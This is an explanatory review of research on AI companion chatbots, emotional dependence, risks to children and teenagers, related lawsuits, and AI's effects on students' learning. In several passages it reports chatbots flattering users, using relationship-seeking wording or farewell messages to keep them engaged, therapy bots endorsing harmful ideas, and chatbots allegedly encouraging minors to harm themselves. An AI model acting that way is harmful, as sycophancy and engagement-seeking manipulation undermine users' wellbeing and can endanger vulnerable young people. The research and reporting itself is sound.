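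Unlike the OpenAI and MIT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group that didn't use a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. Among the 155 people who completed the 21-day study, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

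Replika didn't seem especially habit-forming. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. People who were lonelier or had poorer mental health at the start did not report larger social effects than others.

The Replika group wanted company more than the word-game group after one week and after two, but not at the end of the study. This could be good or bad, because someone who wants company might ring a friend or might open Replika again. Participants who saw the chatbot as more human thought it had affected their relationships more, mostly for the better.

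The trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect or serious harm to one person in 50. Its participants had also not sought out an AI companion, so many of them may have been unlikely to get attached to Replika.

Other research suggests that AI companions can relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) compared people who chatted with a companion over seven days with a control group. In an additional analysis, people who sent more messages had a larger drop in loneliness, although this result was only just statistically significant. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which companions relieved loneliness temporarily, particularly when people felt heard.

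Temporary relief is compatible with finding no change after three or four weeks, because a conversation can make an evening less lonely without giving anyone a new friend. That relief may be well worth having for someone who is housebound or recently bereaved. The risk is that people come to rely on it instead of seeing others, and Suh and colleagues cite research on long-term users that describes this happening.

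### Early signs over a year

Most trials last a month or less, so they can't show how habits develop. In November 2026, Suh and colleagues reported on 114 American adults a year after they took part in a 2024 experiment. For five weeks, one group was asked to have social and emotional conversations with a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while the other used AI as usual. The first group grew more attached to the chatbots, but neither group became measurably more dependent. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use.

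Severe problems were uncommon. The average score for problematic use was 1.6 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. People's reasons for using AI in 2024 predicted their scores in 2025. Those who had used it at all for company or to escape their problems scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't. Even practical motives, such as finding information, predicted somewhat higher scores.

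Suh and colleagues then examined what might connect people's motives for using AI with later problems. Using AI to manage feelings and overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. They estimated these shares separately, so the two can overlap. For people seeking escape, the shares were 52% and 17%. Emotional use also accounted for most of the link for practical motives. Someone who starts using AI for practical tasks and later turns to it for comfort may therefore be at more risk than someone who uses it often but only for practical tasks.

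This result needs some caution because the problematic use scale includes questions about turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness. People who use AI to manage their feelings are bound to score higher on that part. The researchers also measured emotional use and problematic use in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. They didn't measure problematic use in 2024, when some people may already have had the problem.

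The study may have missed some of the people most at risk. The 35 participants from the original experiment who did not complete the follow-up were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and more of them had reported a mental health condition (74% compared with 47%).

### When GPT-4o disappeared

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend or a partner. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and Sam Altman acknowledged that some people were more strongly attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

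OpenAI already had some evidence that changing a model's voice or personality could upset people. In Phang and colleagues' survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in November 2024, both ordinary and heavy users seemed sensitive to such changes, and heavy users reported slightly more distress. Users of smaller services had reacted similarly, including with grief when the companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023.

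Emotional dependence includes distress when a chatbot is unavailable, so the protests over the loss of GPT-4o are good evidence that some people depended on it emotionally. It is hard to estimate how many from the protests, because contented users had no reason to post, and some of those who complained missed the model's writing style or had built their work around it rather than being emotionally dependent on it.

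The protests can't establish that GPT-4o's flattery caused the attachment. Users had also had the model for more than a year, and they might have grieved for a blunter chatbot they had used for as long. Kirk and colleagues' trial offers some support for both flattery and length of use as explanations, since attachment was greater with the friendlier versions but sadness at parting rose with the cold ones too.

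### Effects of design and effects of heavy use

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence that design causes attachment, because they randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. Their trial shows that relationship-seeking behaviour makes people sadder to stop using the chatbot, more reliant on it and more interested in AI companionship, at least over a month. It doesn't show that this behaviour makes people lonelier or more depressed. The experiments on farewell messages show that wording can delay people from leaving, but they didn't follow people for long enough to detect dependence.

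The link between heavy use and poor outcomes is only a correlation, as is the link between short videos and poor attention. Lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. Researchers can adjust for participants' loneliness at the start of a trial, but not for everything that happens later, such as a marriage breaking down in the second week.

Heavy use could still do harm. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends, which would explain the correlation. In the loneliness study, people who sent more messages improved more, but this is no better as evidence that heavy use helps, because they also chose how much to write.

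Researchers have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot for about ten minutes a day and found little sign of lasting harm. Assigning people to talk to one for three hours a day would be hard to justify. A better experiment would recruit people who already do this and pay a randomly chosen half to cut down for a few weeks, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. If those people became less lonely and saw more of their friends, heavy use would be at least partly to blame for their earlier isolation, whereas if they became lonelier, the chatbot had probably been helping them.

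## Risks to children and teenagers

The trials that tracked chatbot users for several weeks enrolled adults, but many users are much younger. Nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13. Surveys show fairly well how many minors use chatbots, but the effects on them are much less certain, and some of the most serious claims come from lawsuits that are still in progress.

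### How many minors use chatbots

The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online. Its figures come from a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, published in October 2026. About 65% had used AI in their free time. Use rose with age, from 36% of 9-year-olds to 55% of 11-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds. Among teenagers, 47% used it at least weekly, compared with 26% of younger children.

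In a Pew Research Center survey in autumn 2025, a similar share of 13- to 17-year-olds, 64%, said they used chatbots (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026). But 90% of students had used one in a third survey, by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). The charity questioned students at schools and districts enrolled in its own programme, who may not resemble young Americans in general. The phrase "in their free time" probably explains little of the gap, since only 67% of children in a separate Common Sense survey in March said they had ever tried a chatbot, according to EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 67% of U.S. Children Ages 9 to 17* (2026).

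Estimates of emotional use vary far more. The table compares the Pew and Jed figures with those from two studies in the medical journal *JAMA Pediatrics*. One is *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), from the research organisation RAND. The other is a Canadian study described in the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

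| Survey | Who answered | When | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 1,458 Americans aged 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12–21 | Published June 2026 | Used a chatbot for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| Ottawa | 39,761 Ontario students in grades 4–12 | May 2025–March 2026 | Asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
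| Jed | More than 5,500 students in 21 US schools and districts | October 2025–April 2026 | Use chatbots for schoolwork and also for company, or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |

Survey estimates of how many teenagers use chatbots for mental health advice differ partly because of how the questions are worded. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas, told NPR that he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" He was using a chatbot while stressed, but he might not call that mental health advice.

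The rate also varies with age. In an earlier RAND survey, from February and March 2025, it was 13.1% overall but 22.2% among those aged 18 and over. If each year of age was equally represented, the rate among 12- to 17-year-olds would have been only about 7%. The rise to 19.2% in the later survey suggests that this kind of use is growing, so surveys taken a year apart would differ even with identical questions.

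Some teenagers may also hide that they use chatbots for emotional support. Nearly two-thirds of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, according to KPRC's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Pew recruited its teenagers through their parents, whereas the Ontario students answered anonymously at school. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* recorded what children typed instead of relying on their memory and candour, but all 3,363 participants had a parental monitoring app on their devices and may have changed their behaviour because of it.

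Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend mostly on how "companion" is defined. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, cites a Common Sense survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one and a Pew survey in which only 9% had used Character.AI. Common Sense counted general chatbots as companions when teenagers used them for personal conversation. In a British survey that the report also cites, 79% of teenagers had used a companion, and their preferred one was usually ChatGPT.

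Most young users don't seem strongly attached to chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users in the October survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot". When asked which platform they couldn't live without, 4% of young people named ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers and 66% of younger children named YouTube. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that children may treat AI as a tool, like a search engine, or may have mixed feelings about it. A small group could still have serious problems.

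### Why minors may be more susceptible

Arguments about teenagers' self-control usually start from the fact that the prefrontal cortex, which helps people plan and resist impulses, is still developing in adolescence, while emotional responses are already strong. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, argue that this could make rewarding conversations with AI harder to stop. They infer this from general research on development. The closest evidence about AI in their review is a survey in which adolescents who had more trouble with inhibition, emotional control and planning were more likely to use AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. That could simply mean that AI helps people who struggle to plan.

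Adolescents are also unusually sensitive to acceptance and rejection by their peers, so a chatbot that never rejects them may be especially appealing. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) reports that researchers writing in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* worry that such a chatbot could disturb how teenagers learn to handle relationships. For example, teenagers who insult a friend are expected to apologise, but they can usually insult a chatbot without having to. JCOTS cites an experiment with 3,000 people in which those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions. This finding supports the concern, but the experiment sampled the general population, so it doesn't show that teenagers are affected more.

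There is more direct evidence that younger users misunderstand chatbots or trust them too readily. According to research cited in *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), younger adolescents are more likely than older ones to attribute human qualities to chatbots. In the Common Sense survey on companions, 13- and 14-year-olds were more likely than older teenagers to trust what a chatbot told them. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency among 11- to 15-year-olds, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust.

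None of this shows that a 17-year-old is at much greater risk than a 19-year-old. The American Psychological Association warns that age is an unreliable guide to maturity, and JCOTS found reports of serious harm among both adults and minors. Researchers could measure the difference by giving teenagers and adults the same chatbots, as Kirk and colleagues did with adults alone, and comparing how attached each group becomes.

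### What studies of minors have found

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on chatbot design with minors. They showed 284 American adolescents, and a parent of each, two short conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said things such as "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you". In the other, it was supportive but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Among the 253 adolescents who gave a usable preference, 67% preferred the first chatbot, 14% preferred the second and 19% liked both equally. Parents were twice as likely to prefer the second (29%), but most still preferred the first.

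Adolescents rated the first chatbot as more human-like, trustworthy and emotionally close. Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and were more anxious than those who preferred the second. They scored 51 on an anxiety scale where 50 is average and the standard deviation is 10, while the others scored 45.

The adolescents read conversations instead of having them, so the study measured first impressions rather than dependence. Only about 35 adolescents preferred the second chatbot, so comparisons with that group are imprecise. The second chatbot also called itself "it" and cited what "research shows", so some adolescents may have disliked its stilted manner more than its honesty about being a machine. Testing a warm chatbot that was equally open about having no feelings would help separate the two explanations.

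The Ontario study is much larger, but it surveyed each student only once. Serious emotional problems, as the study defined them, affected 57.7% of the students who had turned to AI for emotional support and 29.2% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for loneliness, demographics, academic use of AI and whether students felt they mattered to others, the rate among students who had turned to AI for support was 26% higher, rather than nearly double. These factors therefore seem to account for much of the link. But if talking to chatbots makes students lonelier, adjusting for loneliness would hide part of the harm.

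Following the same people over time gives a better idea of whether distress or dependence comes first. In a study of Chinese adolescents described by Nagata and colleagues, those with more anxiety and depression were more likely to become dependent on AI later, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This is the best available evidence that distress leads to dependence more than the reverse. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other research suggest AI use may also worsen the problems that led young people to it.

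Averages can also miss a small group who are badly affected. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,340 people aged 13 to 24, in which 9% of AI users were heavy users with great emotional needs, such as those who had experienced bullying or violence at home. JCOTS describes an analysis of 318 Reddit posts by self-identified teenagers. Some had started using Character.AI for comfort or creative play, then lost sleep, fell behind at school and withdrew from other people. Like the adults' posts about addiction, these posts show that such problems occur but not how often.

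Estimates of how often chatbots harm minors vary widely. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited by Nagata and colleagues, 47.1% reported at least one chatbot-related harm and 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. In a survey by Myers and colleagues, 9% of adolescents reported harmful experiences. The two surveys probably counted different things as harm. Nobody checked the adolescents' answers against their conversations, so the higher figures may include misunderstandings, and the lower one may miss harm that adolescents didn't recognise.

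Other researchers have tested chatbots by posing as teenagers, without putting real ones at risk. In a 2025 test, ten therapy chatbots endorsed harmful ideas in 19 of 60 cases, according to *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*. Nine supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month, but none supported a boy's plan to try cocaine. JCOTS describes another 2025 test of 25 popular chatbots, in which general chatbots responded appropriately to simulated health crises more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion chatbots. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better when a young person states a risk directly, though problems remain. These tests reveal faults that companies can fix, but they don't measure how real teenagers would react.

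Research on minors is limited. Nagata and colleagues' review, published in September 2026, includes only one study that followed adolescents' chatbot dependence and mental health over time, and no trial that randomly assigned minors to use an ordinary chatbot for weeks.

### What young users say they gain

Many young people say chatbots help them. In Myers and colleagues' survey, 65% of adolescents believed that AI had helped them or a friend. Most participants in the RAND study who had asked for mental health advice found it useful. Teenagers in several studies valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged.

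Some teenagers also use chatbots to practise social skills, and nearly 40% of the companion users in the Common Sense survey said they had applied these skills in their real relationships. A shy teenager might, for example, try out several ways of asking to join a group at lunch. McKenzie Craig, a 17-year-old in Massachusetts, told NPR that she asks a chatbot to help her put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed.

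These are users' own judgements, and Cheng and colleagues found that adults tend to rate advice more highly when it agrees with them. But a chatbot's value also depends on what other help is available. The Washington Times (2026) reports that four in ten teenagers with a recent episode of major depression received no mental health services. For some of them, the alternative to a chatbot may be no help at all. Other young people use chatbots alongside professional care. In the RAND study, the odds of asking a chatbot for mental health advice were nearly twice as high among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health.

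### The dispute over feeds and teenagers' mental health

Researchers have studied social media for much longer than chatbots and still disagree about how much it harms adolescents. A 2019 review of more than 80 earlier reviews and key studies, described by JCOTS, found a small negative correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their wellbeing. Much of the research was of low quality, took all its measurements at one time and produced conflicting results. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which loneliness predicted more use of social networks, so low wellbeing may also lead to more use.

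Those who think feeds do serious harm reply that an average is a poor guide to risk. If a feed lowered the wellbeing of one teenager in 50 by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, but in a country with 20 million teenagers the feed would have harmed 400,000. Nagata and colleagues note that problematic use may be more closely associated with poor mental health than total use is. This would make sense if the harm fell mainly on people who can't stop, although scales of problematic use partly measure distress, as the scales for chatbot use do.

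Experiments avoid reverse causation, but the people who left Facebook or Instagram in these trials were mostly adults, and their average benefits were small. Teenagers might benefit more, because they are more sensitive to their peers, or less, because leaving would cut them off from their friends.

Some of the disagreement is about how much proof governments need before they act. The researcher who wrote the 2019 review later advised the British government, with colleagues, that extreme harm to some children justified a policy response even though the effect on children in general remained uncertain. They argued that waiting for better evidence is also risky, because harm may accumulate in the meantime.

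In 2026, juries and courts reached decisions before researchers had agreed. JCOTS reports a $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico for misleading the public about the safety of its platforms. In California, Meta and YouTube were found liable for addictive design. More than 1,400 school districts have sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube, alleging that the platforms' design has made teaching difficult.

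According to JCOTS, lawsuits, whistleblowers and journalists have gradually brought out evidence that the companies would not otherwise have published. It concludes that companies used internal research on design to increase engagement at the expense of users' wellbeing, and that whistleblowers' testimony to Congress revealed wilful disregard for children's safety. If that is right, it is harder for the companies to claim they knew nothing of the risks. But what executives knew doesn't show how many teenagers use a feed compulsively, or how much of that use its design caused. The New Mexico verdict is even weaker evidence on both questions, because it concerned what Meta told the public.

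### Lawsuits over chatbots

Plaintiffs' lawyers are now bringing similar claims against chatbot companies, and some of the earliest cases concerned Character.AI. JCOTS refers to a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl who died by suicide after using the service. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI has settled litigation against it. A settlement doesn't establish whether the product's design caused a death. In 2025 the company stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors.

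Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, the US law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. That protection is harder to apply to a chatbot's replies because the company's own product generates them. Even without this defence, the plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to Stan, its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is unsafe, played a part in mass shootings and led some users to kill themselves. The state also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits with large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Oregon's attorney general sued in November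 (Campbell, 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI told parents and the public that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out whether users were children. The Common Sense finding that many 9- to 12-year-olds use chatbots makes age checks more pressing, but it doesn't show what OpenAI knew about any particular user.

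In their suits, the states present engagement as evidence of manipulation, alleging that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to increase use and make people dependent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. JCOTS describes some of these protections, including software that predicts whether a user is under 18 and applies restrictions, and accounts that parents can link to their children's. OpenAI has also said publicly that it does not optimise ChatGPT for time spent.

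The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 gives some support to the states' engagement claim, but the published accounts don't suggest that OpenAI meant to make users dependent or to target children. The states may not need to prove such intent to win their main claim, which concerns what OpenAI said about safety.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced a suit in October on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after three months of conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT led him into despair, that its safeguards were inadequate and that OpenAI designed it to maximise engagement. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. A court would have to examine the conversations and the rest of his life before deciding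 whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. Even if it did, the fault could have been a failure to recognise danger rather than a design meant to keep him talking.

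## Effects on students' learning and concentration

College-age people send nearly half of all ChatGPT messages, and more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning, according to figures in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Researchers can measure learning more directly than loneliness or attachment, because they can test students without the chatbot. Trials have found losses, gains and many effects close to zero. The results seem to depend partly on whether the chatbot did the students' work or helped them do it.

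### How better work can mean less learning

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. It does no harm when only the result matters, as when an accountant uses a spreadsheet to add up a column. But a teacher sets an essay on carbon capture so that students will learn something by writing it.

Contractor and Reyes describe the trade-off with an economic model. A student working on an essay can put effort into research (reading and searching) or into writing. Both add to her knowledge and improve the essay. An AI can explain the topic, so that she learns more from her research, or it can write the essay, in which case her own work no longer affects its quality.

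In a simplified version with invented numbers, each unit of effort a student puts into researching or writing an essay adds one unit of knowledge, and the essay's quality is her writing effort plus her knowledge. She values each unit of knowledge or quality at 1 and subtracts *x*²/2 for *x* units of effort in either activity. Without AI, a unit of research is worth 2 to her (1 as knowledge and 1 through the essay). A unit of writing is worth 3 because it also improves the essay directly. She continues each activity until another unit would subtract more than it adds. If an AI explains the topic, each unit of research adds 1.5 units of knowledge instead of one.

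| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge gained | Essay quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI explains the topic | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| AI writes the essay | 1 | 1 | 2 | Depends on the AI |
| AI does both | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | Depends on the AI |

If the AI can only write, this student is better off handing over the essay once the AI's version would be worth more than 5.5. Her own would be worth 8, but handing it over saves her a lot of effort. A student who cared more about the subject would hand it over only if the AI could write a better essay than that.

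A student who uses AI may not notice if she learns less, since her mark may go up and the exam that would reveal the gap comes weeks later. People can also mistake following a clear explanation for being able to produce it. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students with access to AI did better on a test than students without it but rated their knowledge no higher, so students can presumably also fail to notice when they have learned less.

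### The Turkish maths trial

The best-known evidence of harm comes from a field experiment in Turkish high schools, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; journal version 2025). Bastani, Bastani and colleagues divided nearly a thousand students into three groups to practise maths. One group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. The third had no chatbot. The students, in grades 9 to 11, practised in four 90-minute sessions, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

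| Compared with no chatbot | Marks during practice | Marks in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

By Contractor and Reyes's figures, the 17% drop is about five marks out of 100, or 0.19 standard deviations. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The students also misjudged how much they had learned, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

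*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss but did not improve exam results. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice marks, but scored about the same in the exam as students who had practised alone. Marks that students earn with a chatbot's help are therefore a very poor guide to what they have learned. The trial covered only four sessions with GPT-4, so it doesn't show what a year with a newer model would do.

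### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

People often cite *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, for the stronger claim that chatbots weaken thinking. In that study, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written.

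The researchers also reported lingering effects when ChatGPT users later wrote unaided, which they called "cognitive debt". That finding rests on a final session with 18 participants (*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, 2026), only some of whom had been using ChatGPT. In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings, inconsistencies in the reported results and missing detail that would make the work hard to reproduce.

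The finding on recall is easy to believe, since people tend to remember little of a text they didn't write. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. A person who lets a tool do part of a task will probably show less brain activity during it, but that isn't evidence of lasting damage.

### What the trials of 2026 found

Larger trials have since reported both positive and negative effects, which the table gives in standard deviations. For comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 across 747 trials of educational programmes of all kinds. The figures for Sierra Leone, Nottingham and Munich come from their survey of other research.

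| Where | Students | What they could use | Effect on later marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | 1,423 | Gemini's Guided Learning in half of maths lessons for eight weeks | +0.26 |
| Middlebury College, US | 211 | Any chatbot during a 35-minute assignment | +0.28 at once, +0.21 a week later |
| University of Nottingham, UK | 572 | ChatGPT while practising Esperanto | +0.04, or −0.12 with written advice on using it (neither significant) |
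| Technical University of Munich, Germany | 275 | ChatGPT or a purpose-built tutor during a programming exercise | −0.01 and −0.07 (no gain from either) |
| University of Maryland, US | 2,379 | An AI tutor built into a course for a semester | −0.37 in final grades |

In Contractor and Reyes's own Middlebury trial, students had to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and a randomly chosen group could use AI. That group answered 63.5% of questions correctly on a test without AI, compared with 56.3% for the others. A week later, the gap had shrunk to 3.9 percentage points, which was only weakly significant. The AI group broke the rules more often on the first test, though nobody broke them on the second. The researchers estimate that this explains about a fifth of the initial gap.

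The students who had ChatGPT write for them got much better marks for their first essay, by 1.5 standard deviations, but they had no advantage in the essay they wrote unaided a week later. Those who had used it only for explanations still did somewhat better on the test. This pattern fits the model, but the evidence is tentative because the students chose how to use ChatGPT and only about six or seven used it purely to do the writing.

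The trial also gave everyone the same amount of time, whereas at home a student who finishes early can stop working. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI use mainly hurt those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored just as well.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found similar signs in millions of answers on ALEKS, an online maths platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems, which they could easily paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems. They also did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone had used a chatbot, but FutureEd notes that the change in behaviour grew over nearly three years and disappeared under supervision, which is hard to explain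 without chatbot use.

The Maryland trial is the most worrying, because the university built the assistant to help students learn. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost wanted evidence before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues therefore randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their classes. Their paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, compares sections of the same course and finds that access lowered final grades and cut activity on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was larger for first-generation college students.

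Students may have visited the course website less because the assistant answered questions they would otherwise have looked up there. If so, the substitution did not improve their grades. The size of the loss in grades is uncertain because there were so few instructors that one or two strict markers could shift the result, and because the estimate across all courses was smaller (0.29) and only weakly significant.

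The Sierra Leone trial, which Google took part in, found a gain. Teachers set the objectives, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the material afterwards. The trial therefore tested a way of teaching as well as a chatbot, and it doesn't show what pupils would do with the same tool alone in the evening.

Reviews agree that the average effect is positive and modest. Contractor and Reyes put it at 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other trials. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* re-examined 1,840 results from 67 earlier reviews and found strong signs that researchers publish favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. Correcting for this cut the average by about two-thirds, to 0.196. The likely result of any new study ranged from a very large loss to a very large gain, so the average does little to help a school choose a product. According to Computing's *Publisher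 withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*, in April 2026 a publisher withdrew one of the most optimistic reviews, which combined 51 studies of ChatGPT, because of "discrepancies".

Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a more selective review in November 2026, covering 52 studies that met their standard for showing cause and effect. They conclude that AI is more promising when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, although neither use has consistent effects. They found no evidence on whether gains last longer than about a week.

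### Study modes, tutors and the easier option

An ordinary chatbot will usually solve a problem if a student asks it to. A study mode makes the chatbot ask questions, give hints and check the student's understanding. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google introduced Guided Learning in Gemini the following month. A purpose-built AI tutor may also include solutions, lessons and exercises that teachers have prepared.

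Well-designed AI tutors can help students learn. In a Harvard physics course with fewer than 200 students, those who used a purpose-built AI tutor in their rooms learned more than twice as much as those who attended the usual class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*. In a trial with 165 British pupils, an AI tutor did at least as well as human tutors (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025). However, human tutors checked all the AI's messages before they were sent and changed nearly a quarter of them by more than a character or two.

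Students don't always learn more when a chatbot withholds answers. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues in which 199 American college students practised with one of two kinds of chatbot. Those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those who first had to work through encouragement and hints. In a German trial, adding prompts about study strategies to a chatbot made no difference to what pupils learned. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance matters, since the successful Turkish tutor relied on material from teachers.

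A study mode also doesn't help students who switch it off. Among the Middlebury students who used ChatGPT, 61% used it only in ways that supported their own work, which suggests many people will choose the harder option. But proctors were watching these students, who could win money by doing well on the tests. The ALEKS data suggest that unsupervised students with homework to finish are less conscientious. At Nottingham, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

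Getting answers from AI may also make people less willing to keep working on a hard problem later. In three experiments by Liu, Christian and colleagues, AI help improved people's results in maths and reading, but they gave up sooner and did worse when they no longer had it. Contractor and Reyes report that people who asked for hints scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on unaided problems than those who asked for answers. As at Middlebury, people chose which kind of help to request, and the more determined ones may have preferred hints.

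These results pose a problem for a company that judges its product by how much people use it. In Cao and colleagues' trial, students with the hint-giving chatbot submitted their work more often and put in more mental effort, yet learned less. A company that counted messages could have picked the worse version. Return visits can mislead it in the opposite direction, since a student who pastes in ten problems and leaves within two minutes has good reason to return with the next assignment, and the company never sees the student's exam results. Ratings don't solve the problem either, because Walker and colleagues found that students often like AI tools that haven't improved their learning.

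Educational software is more often used too little than too much. Barshay describes a "five-percent problem", in which only about 5% of students use such programs as much as their makers recommend. Goblins, an AI maths tutor that can talk to pupils through a cartoon of their teacher, did better in Arizona, where half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week with it. Those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in maths than similar pupils who used it less, though they may simply have been more motivated. Pupils cannot benefit from a tutor they never open, so making one appealing is a reasonable aim if its makers also check what pupils can do without it.

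### Free subscriptions and campus deals

AI companies try to win students as customers early by offering free subscriptions. In April 2025 OpenAI gave college students in the United States and Canada free access to ChatGPT Plus until the end of May, which covered final exams. Google offered American college students a free subscription that lasted through the following spring's exams. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT to whole universities, and in 2025 California State University agreed to provide it to more than 460,000 students.

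Clear explanations and finished essays are both most useful to students during exam season. Which one a free subscription encourages depends on how students use it, which sign-up counts don't measure.

The case for these offers is that they widen access. Without them, richer students can pay for a better model while their classmates use the free one. Human tutoring raises test scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, according to research that Contractor and Reyes cite, but few families or schools can afford much of it. An AI tutor that achieved half that gain would be valuable in places with few teachers, and the Sierra Leone trial suggests this is possible.

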